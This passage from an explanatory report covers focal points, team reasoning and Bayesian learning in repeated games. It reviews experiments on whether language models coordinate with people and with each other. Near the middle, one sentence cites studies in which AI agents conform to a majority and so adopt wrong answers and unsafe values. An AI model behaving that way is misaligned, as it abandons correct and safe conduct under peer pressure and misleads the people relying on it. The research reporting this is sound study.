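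Bacharach and Robert Sugden also developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will probably do?" The player looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, then carries out their own part. This leads to a different choice from level-k reasoning when the best meeting point is something nobody would choose for its own sake. If four prizes are pleasant and a fifth is useless, a team reasoner may choose the useless one because it is the only one of its kind.

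Sugden, Mehta, Starmer and Nicholas Bardsley compared the two theories in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, published in 2010. Participants picked an option, guessed what a partner had chosen, or tried to coordinate with a partner. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results with a normalised score, the match rate multiplied by the number of options. Choosing at random scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

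In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when simply picking an option, 1.98 when guessing what others would pick, and 2.18 when both were trying to match. Most of the improvement came from thinking about what others would choose, as level-k predicts. In Amsterdam the scores were 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85, so guessing helped very little and people did much better only when both were trying to match. They also turned more often to an option that lacked a feature all the others had. The Amsterdam results look more like team reasoning, so people probably use both methods, depending on the questions and the setting.

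### Whether following a focal point is rational

Showing that focal points work is easier than explaining why a rational player should use them. Ann has a reason to say heads only if Bob is likely to say heads, and Bob is in the same position. Heads comes first in the phrase "heads or tails", but that doesn't give either of them a reason to say it unless they expect the other to act on it.

That expectation does not have to be strong. With n equally good options, naming the focal one is better than choosing at random whenever the partner will name it with probability above 1/n. If Ann knows that about half of people name a rose when asked for any flower, she has more than enough evidence to say "rose". Her choice is rational by the ordinary standard because it is a best response to a well-founded belief.

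But her belief comes from knowing people, and she could not have worked it out from Bob's rationality.

Team reasoning does not remove this gap. Ann can conclude that "we should both say heads" because it would be good for the pair, but she still has to believe that Bob thinks in the same way. Harsanyi and Selten's argument for hunting stag has the same weakness. This weakness matters less for a coin, where Ann only has to think Bob is slightly more likely to say heads than tails, than in the stag hunt, where she has to be 75% sure that her partner will hunt stag.

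The threshold also suggests why players in the Chicago game coordinate much less when their payoffs are unequal. With equal payoffs, player 1 should go to the Sears Tower if the probability that player 2 will go there is above 50%. With unequal payoffs, the threshold is 110/210, or about 52%. That change is too small to explain the large loss of coordination. More likely, the unequal payoffs give both players a second thing to notice, and neither can tell whether the other will act on the building's fame or on the extra $10.

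### Models that try to match, and models that try to differ

Language models are trained on text about the same cities, flowers and coins that people read about, so they may share people's focal points. They may also choose the same options as each other simply because they are similar programs. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish primary algorithmic monoculture, the similarity that models show by default, from strategic algorithmic monoculture, the similarity they add or remove when they have an incentive to.

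To separate the two, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models the same 12 questions under three instructions: give any valid answer, match another language model's answer, or differ from it. They asked each model each question 50 times under each instruction and compared the answers with those of the 301 people, some of whom earned the bonus for differing.

| Who is answering | Any answer will do | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
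|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Every figure in the table is a rate of agreement, so a low number in the last column means success. Models agreed more when they had an incentive to match and less when they had an incentive to differ, but much of their agreement was present without any incentive. Two different models with no incentive matched more often than two people who were trying to match.

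The instructions to match and to differ also told models to think thoroughly, while the basic instruction did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this request to the basic instruction, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. Relative to this lower baseline, the incentive to match raised agreement by more than the table implies, and the incentive to differ reduced it by less.

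Individual models varied a lot. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model agreed with itself 37% of the time by default and 74% when trying to match. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 89% to 79%, so its attempts to find a better meeting point made it less predictable. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some of the models' answers show them reasoning about what would make a good meeting point. When asked for any positive number, they most often said 7, and only about 6% said 1. When they were trying to match, 79% said 1. When asked for a letter, trying to match moved them from A towards E, the most common letter in English text, so that 50% chose E and 46% chose A. People trying to match chose A 73% of the time and E 6%. At these rates, a model and a person would match on about 37% of attempts, compared with about 54% for two people. Choosing E may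 be sensible with a partner that thinks about letter frequencies, but it is a poor choice with a person.

If two agents choose at random, differing is easier than matching, since their choices among 26 letters differ 25 times in 26. But two copies of a program that always gives the same output for the same input can never differ. Models that agreed more by default also agreed more when asked to differ. Many produced reasoning that favored an obscure answer, but another copy often chose the same one. When asked for a shape, the models avoided "triangle" and "circle", but 20% of their answers were "pentagon". Gemma 3 27B still agreed with itself 93% of the time.

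Ballestero and colleagues tried several remedies:

- When models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. They could produce plenty of answers, but did not choose among them evenly.
- A higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, helped models differ and made them worse at matching.
- Telling models that the partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points, upwards for matching and downwards for differing.

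The last result differs from GPT-5.2's behaviour in Cat & Dog, where the model almost entirely stopped choosing the safe option when given the same information. This may be partly because naming a flower involves no safe option.

Agents can get worse results outside the laboratory when they fail to choose different options. In an example that Ballestero and colleagues adapt from earlier work, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can concentrate on CVs or on letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different sources, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both choose the same source, they make the same mistakes, and the share falls to 69%.

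### What stands out to a model

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models, shuffling the options because models tend to favour whichever comes first. On the Amsterdam questions, Llama models trying to coordinate with one another scored 2.24 and Qwen models scored 1.92, compared with 1.85 for people. On the Nottingham questions, Llama models scored 2.50, Qwen models 2.14 and people 2.18. When the researchers pooled models from different families, agreement fell, and people did clearly better than the pooled models on the Nottingham questions.

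The largest gaps between people and models came from questions where people relied on everyday experience. Offered five times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and scored 4.33, meaning two of them matched about 87% of the time. Models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That singles out one option, but as in Bacharach's theory, it works only if the partner has noticed the same thing.

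Thinking for longer did not help. At its higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then took the first option in a randomly ordered list. When Aharon and colleagues told it to answer as a person from Nottingham would, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league, although 2000 was the more obvious choice. More time may help a model that can test its strategy, as it helped the coding agents in Hanabi and Overcooked. GPT-oss-120B could not test its choices in this task, and further reasoning gave it more chances to move away from what its partner would find obvious.

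The instruction to think like a local raised agreement among the models, to 2.66 for Llama and 2.31 for Qwen in Nottingham. Aharon and colleagues describe this as matching or surpassing human performance, but the scores measure how well models match other models. They also mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. With the ordinary instruction for coordinating, the mixed group in Nottingham scored 0.87 lower than people alone, which is a drop of about 17 percentage points in the match rate on a question with five options. The instruction to think like a local reduced the loss to 0.49 in Nottingham, and from 0.54 to 0.09 in Amsterdam. An agent meant to work with people should therefore practise with people's answers, since models can agree closely with each other and still match people poorly.

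Models did better in a game with some competition. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several discs. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player it was assigned to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree on a complete division, and every one is an equilibrium. An obvious solution is to give each disc to the player whose square is nearer.

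| Player 1, paired with a human player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| A program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| A program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

The model did better than the people for both sides, though not as well as the simple distance rule. The human choices came from an earlier experiment, so those players could not react to the greedy program. If both players claimed everything, each would lose 20.8.

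Aharon and colleagues also asked models to predict where missing hikers had turned up, using maps of 65 real incidents. Advising them to think about paths, landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. The reduction was 170 metres in 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing where the hiker was, so a search team could not know beforehand whether the advice applied. This is also a weaker test of coordination than the other tasks, because a lost hiker may not be trying to meet anyone at a landmark.

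### A thousand agents that can see one another

In August 2026, Öz reported in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* on agents that reached agreement without being rewarded for it or told to agree. The research is from *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), and a later version appeared in *Science Advances*, also in August 2026.

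The experiment goes as follows:

1. Half of the agents start with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k", and half with the other, such as "z".
2. The program picks one agent at random and shows it the current opinion of every other agent, under a random name. The prompt describes the others as the agent's friends.
3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier rounds.
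4. The program repeats this until all the agents agree or time runs out.

Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. De Marzo and colleagues found that for nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

which physicists also use to describe how atoms in a magnet line up. The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% of the others hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 3.75 then chooses that opinion 82% of the time, while one with a β of 0.5 does so 55% of the time.

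A group of N agents reaches full agreement quickly only if β is above roughly ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

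These agents had a much easier problem than two strangers who choose once, because none of them had to predict what a partner would find salient. At the start m is 0 and the formula gives each opinion a probability of one half, so the agents begin in the same position as two strangers with two identical levers. Chance then puts one opinion slightly ahead, and later agents see this and follow the majority, which brings the group to agreement.

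Because models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", De Marzo and colleagues used meaningless letters instead and swapped them at random between rounds. This removed the kind of cue that a focal point needs. Two models that had to match without seeing each other could have done so by both choosing "yes".

The result is evidence that models conform, and conformity is useful only if the majority has settled on something harmless. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two follow-up studies in which conformity can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values.

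### Whether shared training data counts as prior coordination

Prior coordination is anything that fits agents' strategies to each other before play, whether or not anyone intended it. Two copies of one model have a great deal of it, because they share every parameter and would give identical answers to identical questions if the randomness in their output were turned off. Their 72% match rate is therefore weak evidence of how often either would match an unfamiliar agent.

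Different models are a harder case. Their developers trained them separately, and presumably nobody chose the training text so that they would name the same city. One could compare the text to a common culture. Schelling's two visitors to New York had both heard of Grand Central Station, and nobody calls them a prearranged team for that reason. But the shared text still makes the models' strategies fit together. Different models match 36% of the time with no incentive, and when they try to match, their ideas about what a partner will find obvious come from much the same text.

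Shared training data, like shared human culture, seems best treated as partial prior coordination, whose strength depends on the partner and the question. It can be strong for flowers and weak for an unfamiliar signal, as when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite meanings to the same light. Focal points work because most strangers share much more than the payoffs, and they do not solve the problem for strangers who share nothing else.

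To measure how much of a model's success depends on this shared background, researchers can record how often models agree when they have no reason to, replace familiar names with random ones, and pair each model with people and with models from other developers. A designer who knows that the partner comes from the same culture should use that knowledge, since ignoring it would mean choosing a flower at random when most people would say "rose".

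## Learning a partner's strategy by Bayesian updating

Strangers who share no focal point can still learn about each other if they meet repeatedly. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over the strategies its partner might follow. After each round, it gives more weight to the strategies that made the partner's action likely and plays a best response to its new belief. A strategy here is a plan for the whole repeated game, so it can include reactions such as "hunt hare for three days if my partner lets me down".

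Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players of an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs, start with their own beliefs about the others, update them by Bayes' rule, and maximise expected payoff. The main condition is that each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others are actually using, which theorists call a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, under this condition, the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run and their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't need a common prior, which strangers can seldom justify.

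### An example with three strategies

Suppose Ann and Bob repeat the stag hunt every day, with 4 each for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting stag alone. Ann thinks Bob follows one of three strategies:

- Steady: always hunt stag.
- Copycat: hunt stag on the first day, then do whatever Ann did the day before.
- Coin: toss a coin every day.

Ann first gives each strategy a probability of 1/3. The chance that Bob hunts stag on the first day is then 5/6, so stag is worth about 3.3 and she hunts it. Bob, who is a copycat, hunts stag too. A coin-tosser would have done so only half the time, so the probability of Coin falls to 20% and the other two rise to 40% each. After five days of this, the probability of Coin is 1.5%, and Ann is over 99% sure that Bob will hunt stag the next day. Steady and copycat players behave identically as long as she hunts stag, so she never finds out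 which Bob is, but her forecasts are still accurate.

Now suppose Ann is more suspicious. She starts with 80% probability on Coin and 10% on each of the others, and she cares only about today's catch.

| Day | Steady | Copycat | Coin | Chance Bob hunts stag | Ann hunts | Bob hunts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 60% | Hare | Stag |
| 2 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 50% | Hare | Hare |
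| 3 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 33% | Hare | Hare |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25% | Hare | Hare |
| 11 | 0% | 99% | 1% | Under 1% | Hare | Hare |

By day 11, Ann is almost certain that Bob copies her, and she is right. She goes on hunting hare because she expects him to hunt hare too. If she cared more about the future, she would hunt stag once, catch nothing that day, and get 4 instead of 3 from then on. If each day matters to her δ times as much as the day before, this is worth doing when 4δ > 3, or δ > 0.75.

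Both of Ann's priors contain a grain of truth and lead to accurate forecasts and stable play, but the equilibrium is worth 4 a day under one prior and 3 a day under the other.

### Why the grain of truth matters

The suspicious Ann gives Copycat a probability of 10%, so she gives any course of play at least a tenth of its true probability. If her forecasts stayed bad, the ratio of her probability to the true one would shrink towards zero. It can't fall below a tenth, so her forecasts have to improve.

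A prior can cover every possible sequence of play and still lack a grain of truth. Suppose Ann considers every sequence of stags and hares equally likely. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, points out that a belief of this kind is equivalent to being certain that the partner tosses a fair coin each round. After watching Bob hunt stag a thousand times in a row, Ann would still put the chance of another stag at 50%. Her prior lacks a grain of truth because there are infinitely many sequences, so each one, including the one Bob is following, has a probability of zero.

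### When both agents are learning

Bob's copycat strategy was fixed from the start. If he is a Bayesian learner like Ann, his strategy is to update a belief about her and act on it. Ann's prior then has to include that strategy, which depends on Bob's prior about her. His prior in turn has to include her strategy, which depends on her prior about him.

An example from Nachbar, adapted to a game with two equal levers, shows how simple beliefs fail this test. Ann is certain that Bob pulls the left lever with the same probability every round, but she doesn't know that probability and starts with a uniform belief about it. If he has pulled left k times in n rounds, she estimates the probability that he pulls left next as (k + 1)/(n + 2). She pulls left if this is above 1/2 and right if it is below. Bob reasons about her the same way.

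Suppose Ann pulls left whenever she is undecided and Bob pulls right. They miss in the first round. Ann now puts the chance that Bob will pull left at 1/3, so she pulls right, while Bob expects Ann to pull left, so he pulls left, and they miss again. Each has now seen one left and one right, so they are undecided again and the cycle repeats, and they never match. Each is sure that the other doesn't react to anything, although both react every round. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain of being the more sophisticated one.

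A few small sets of strategies avoid the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always scores higher in a single round but both players do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A Bayesian who expects such a partner will cooperate until the partner's defection seems close enough and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the set. Two such learners either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, the best response is no longer in the set, so the learners' priors no longer contain a grain of truth.

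Nachbar proved that this difficulty is common. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet three conditions at once:

- Learnability: whichever of the strategies under consideration the players follow, their forecasts become accurate.
- Consistency: each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.
- Diversity: for each strategy one player might follow, the other has strategies that answer it in simple ways, such as always pulling the same lever or always pulling the opposite one.

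The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any rule Ann might follow in the two-lever game, Bob has a rule that always pulls the other lever. Diversity requires her prior to allow for this rule, and learnability means she would eventually notice it. She would then want to change her own rule, so her original rule was not a best response in every situation she considered possible. This is true of every rule, so consistency fails.

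The main exceptions are games in which one action is at least as good as any other whatever the partner does, such as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always best. The result still holds when players randomise and only come close to a best response, so bounded rationality does not avoid the problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, found that in some very simple games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, they almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

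### Learning only the play that happens

An evil twin in the two-lever game earns nothing, and neither does Ann. A Bob who is trying to match would never play this way once he could predict her. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore requires players to learn only the play that their own near-optimal strategies produce, rather than every possible course of play. Norman proved that if both players stay close to a best response to their beliefs and learn to predict the resulting play, they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium.

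If the two learners who always missed had happened to match on left in the first round, each would then have put the chance of another left at 2/3, and both would have kept choosing left. Each would still have been mistaken in thinking that the other follows a fixed probability, but that belief would have fit everything the other did.

Norman's result has its own exceptions. To identify them, compare two payoffs for Ann. One is her minmax payoff, the lowest average to which Bob can hold her if she responds as well as she can. The other is the most she can get from a single action if Bob replies in his own interest:

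Φ* = max over a of [ min over b in BR(a) of u(a, b) ],

where a is Ann's action, BR(a) is the set of Bob's best responses to it, and u is her payoff. Norman's version of the impossibility result applies if Φ* is below the minmax payoff for both players. Nachbar's main condition uses a lower figure, what Ann gets from her best single action if Bob replies in the way that is worst for her. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to meet, but each prefers a different place.

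| Game | Ann's minmax payoff | Best single action, worst reply | Best single action, self-interested reply (Φ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal levers, 1 for a match | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes, 2 at the favourite place and 1 at the other | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies, 1 for winning | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three games are in Nachbar's class, but only matching pennies is in Norman's, which also includes games like rock-paper-scissors. Norman's impossibility result applies only when players care little enough about the future. It matters little for a cooperative agent, which doesn't need to predict its opponent in a two-player zero-sum game.

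Norman gives two examples of beliefs that work in coordination games. In one, each player knows that the other's strategy depends only on a limited number of recent rounds and starts with a uniform prior over all such strategies. The players then have near-optimal strategies in which they randomise until they match and stay matched afterwards. They have to know the limit on memory, because otherwise no amount of evidence could rule out that a partner who has behaved one way for a million rounds will then do something new.

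The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but two strangers who start from that prior might still choose different ones. In Norman's other example, which comes from Alvaro Sandroni, both players believe that the other will strictly reciprocate, so both cooperate from the start and grow confident that the other will too. This is learning only in a limited sense, because their priors already lead them to cooperate. Norman describes the grain of truth as a weaker form of the coordination of beliefs that Nash equilibrium requires. On that view, Bayesian learning reduces the need for prior coordination but doesn't remove it.

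### Reflective oracles

Another response to the circularity is to build a set of strategies large enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about itself. One obstacle is that two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, add that even a procedure that avoided this loop would face a version of the liar's paradox, because a program could use the procedure to predict its own output and then output the opposite.

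They avoid both problems by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can consult, including the programs it is asked about. A program asks the oracle whether some program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

This freedom resolves the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

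Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to solve the grain of truth problem in a very general setting. Their set contains every strategy that a computer program can follow. It also contains the best responses of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole set. To choose between two actions, such an agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2,

where V(a) and V(b) are the expected values of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. A yes means a is better and a no means b is better, and if they are equally good, it doesn't matter which answer the oracle gives.

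The set is large, so an agent may have to give its partner's actual program very little prior weight. A natural prior gives a program a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits. If a partner's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, the agent's forecasts could be no better than coin tosses for up to about 1,000 rounds. Also, no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can compute better and better approximations, but nobody can tell when an answer will no longer change.

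The agents must also consult the same oracle. Suppose each of two agents in the two-lever game asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to pull left, and pulls left if the answer is yes. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, because both agents then pull left, but so is one that always answers no or one that answers at random. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the agents play. If two designers chose different oracles, their agents would face the original coordination problem again.

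Even with a grain of truth, Bayesian agents can keep playing badly if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. One wins if the coins match and repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails. The other wins if they differ, but it always plays heads and so wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of its opponent. It never tries tails because its prior gives a high probability to a world in which playing tails even once leads to zero reward forever, which is worse than winning a third of the time. It therefore never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

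Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, so it occasionally takes actions that look bad given its beliefs as a whole. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1, even if they don't know the game at the start. The agents still don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wyeth and colleagues (2025) also used reflective oracles to give agents hypotheses that cover worlds containing other agents of the same kind.

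### Agents that are also uncertain about themselves

The Bayesian agents described so far have beliefs about everything except themselves. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when others are predicting the agent in turn. Their "embedded" agent is also uncertain about its own algorithm. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, its partners and the environment, and it predicts both its own actions and its observations.

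Such an agent can use what it learns about itself to learn about its partner. Two agents may be alike because they run the same underlying model or because they found similar solutions to the same task. If the agent thinks it and its partner are alike, the fact that it is about to cooperate is evidence that its partner will too.

Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other loses 5. An agent believes that, whichever action it takes, its partner will take the same action with probability s. The expected value of cooperating is then 3s − 5(1 − s) = 8s − 5, and that of defecting is 5(1 − s). Cooperating is better if s is above 10/13, or about 77%. If the agent instead treats its partner's action as independent of its own, defecting is better whatever the partner does.

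Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent responds to the actual similarities. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

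In a Nash equilibrium, each agent evaluates a change of action while holding the other players' strategies fixed, so two identical copies in a single prisoner's dilemma both defect. An embedded agent considering the same change also revises its estimate of what its partner will do, so the copies can both cooperate. A subjective embedded equilibrium also allows agents to hold wrong beliefs that their play never tests. For example, two agents that always cooperate never see what happens when one of them defects, so they could keep overestimating how alike they are.

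Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, and it recommends defecting because an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view and argue that it follows from a preference for simple explanations. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent whose prior favours short descriptions expects some similarity from the start.

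They again rely on reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth, so real agents can only approximate the construction. It also suits copies of one model better than unrelated agents. Two copies have good reason to expect similarity, but an agent that assumed the same of an unrelated partner would lose 5 whenever it cooperated and the partner didn't.

### Language models that sample from their beliefs

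Kalai and Lehrer's players always choose the best action given their beliefs, while language models choose partly at random. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models them as agents that draw one possible strategy for the partner from their current belief and play a best response to it. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, this loses at most

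D = 1 − Σ p(g)²

compared with a best response to the whole belief, where p(g) is the probability the agent gives to strategy g. D is the chance that two draws from the belief would differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another loses at most 0.18, and one that is 99% sure loses at most about 0.02.

Kang proves that if each agent eventually plays close to a best response to its own belief and learns to predict the actual course of play, the agents' play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof adapts Norman's argument and excludes the same class of games. For agents that sample, Kang assumes that the partner's true strategy is on a finite list, which amounts to assuming the grain of truth. Kang also assumes that the agents eventually tell apart any strategies on the list whose differences would affect their payoffs.

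The second assumption is stronger than it looks. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who always cooperates and one who retaliates against defection behave identically until someone defects. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, so an agent that samples from its beliefs will eventually draw that strategy and defect. A maximising agent would keep cooperating if it gave enough weight to retaliation. In the experiment, Kang used short lists of strategies without near-duplicates of the intended one, so that observed play could rule out the wrong ones.

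The experiment paired two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, in five repeated games. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes. In the third, Promo, two firms decide when to run promotions. In Samaritan, one player can help another, who may work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses a product's quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. The copies couldn't communicate, but they saw every past action. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing each round. Kang repeated each condition 20 times.

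The model used one of three decision rules. Under the direct rule, it named an action with its reasoning switched off. Under the predict-then-act rule, it first predicted the partner's next action and then chose its own. Under the sampling rule, it inferred a strategy for its partner from the list, and a program simulated future rounds to find the best reply.

Kang measured success in rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The broad measure counted any pair of actions that belonged either to an equilibrium of the one-round game or to a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. For the strict measure, Kang described one cooperative strategy in the prompt, told each agent to expect its partner to follow it, and counted only play on that strategy's path. Kang also ran both tests without telling the agents the payoffs, which they had to learn from noisy private observations. The table gives the range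 across the five games.

| Decision rule | Any equilibrium | Cooperative path | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Cooperative path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% in four games, 0% in Lemons | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| Sample a strategy and plan ahead | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

The broad measure is easy to satisfy because, in the prisoner's dilemma, it counts mutual defection (a payoff of 0 each) as well as mutual cooperation (3 each). Agents that looked only one round ahead reached stable play in nearly every game, but they didn't stay on the cooperative path even when the prompt described it. This fits Kang's theory, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on how much defecting now would lower a player's later payoffs.

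The sampling rule's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence of how it would perform between strangers, because both agents were copies of one model and the prompt told them which equilibrium to aim for. Kang presents the strict test as a check on whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they have favourable beliefs about their partner. Agents with no prior arrangement would first have to settle on a plan.

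### Reaching a good equilibrium

None of these convergence theorems implies that players will reach a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. Ann ends up hunting hare if she starts out suspicious and stag if she starts out trusting, and she learns correctly in both cases. In Sandroni's example, the players cooperate because they start out believing in reciprocity. A designer who wants a good outcome therefore has to choose a prior that leans towards cooperative strategies, or an agent patient enough to test whether its partner would respond to cooperation. Testing requires a sacrifice, though, such as a day without food for Ann, and it is worthwhile only if the partner notices and the game lasts long enough.

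*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a forum post, proposes a learning rule aimed at this problem. The rule builds on infra-Bayesianism, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The post argues that the rule would lead players of repeated games to Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, but presents this as a research direction.

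When agents' interests differ, Pareto optimality does not determine which outcome to choose. In Kang's Samaritan game, the helper gets 2 and the recipient loses 1 in each round on the cooperative path. Both get 0 in the one-round equilibrium, so the recipient does better if the agents never learn to cooperate.

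## Cooperating with a partner who is also learning

A Bayesian agent depends on its prior, and it is especially hard to choose a prior that covers a partner who is also learning. A designer who trusts no prior can instead ask for a guarantee that the agent will eventually do about as well as if it had known its partner's strategy from the start. This is easy with a partner who always pulls the same lever, because the agent can try each lever and keep the one that works. But if the partner reacts to what the agent does, trying something out can change how the partner behaves from then on.

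### Two ways to measure regret

External regret, the usual measure for learning agents, compares what an agent earned with what its best single action would have earned if the partner had made the same moves. Suppose Ann and Bob repeat a prisoner's dilemma that gives them 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Bob plays tit-for-tat and Ann always cooperates, so she earns 2 a round. If Bob's moves are held fixed, defecting would have earned her 3 a round, so her external regret grows by 1 each round. But if she starts defecting to reduce it, Bob defects too from the next round on, and she then gets only 1 a round.

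Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, trace this weakness to the measure's origins in games with large populations, where one player's actions hardly affect what the others do later.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use adaptive regret instead:

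max over e in E of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ).

Here π is Ann's strategy, φ is Bob's, and V is Ann's long-run average payoff. E is a list of alternatives, such as "always pull lever 4". The first term is what Ann would have earned by following the best alternative from the first round, with Bob reacting to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating earns 2 against tit-for-tat and always defecting earns 1. If those are the alternatives, Ann has no adaptive regret when she cooperates.

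Sometimes no strategy can avoid adaptive regret. In one of Loftin and Oliehoek's examples, Ann chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and the numbers are Ann's payoffs.

| | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 | Bob: b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann: a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two "grim trigger" strategies. Under the first, he plays b1 until Ann plays a2, and then plays b3 forever. Under the second, he plays b2 until she plays a1, and then plays b3 forever. Ann could earn 2 a round against either if she knew which it was, but since she doesn't, her first move may trigger b3 forever. If she starts with a1 with probability q, she averages at most 1 + q against the first strategy and 2 − q against the second. These bounds add up to 3, so she can't guarantee an average of more than 3/2, and her regret against at least one of the two strategies is 1/2 or more.

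### Partners who forgive mistakes

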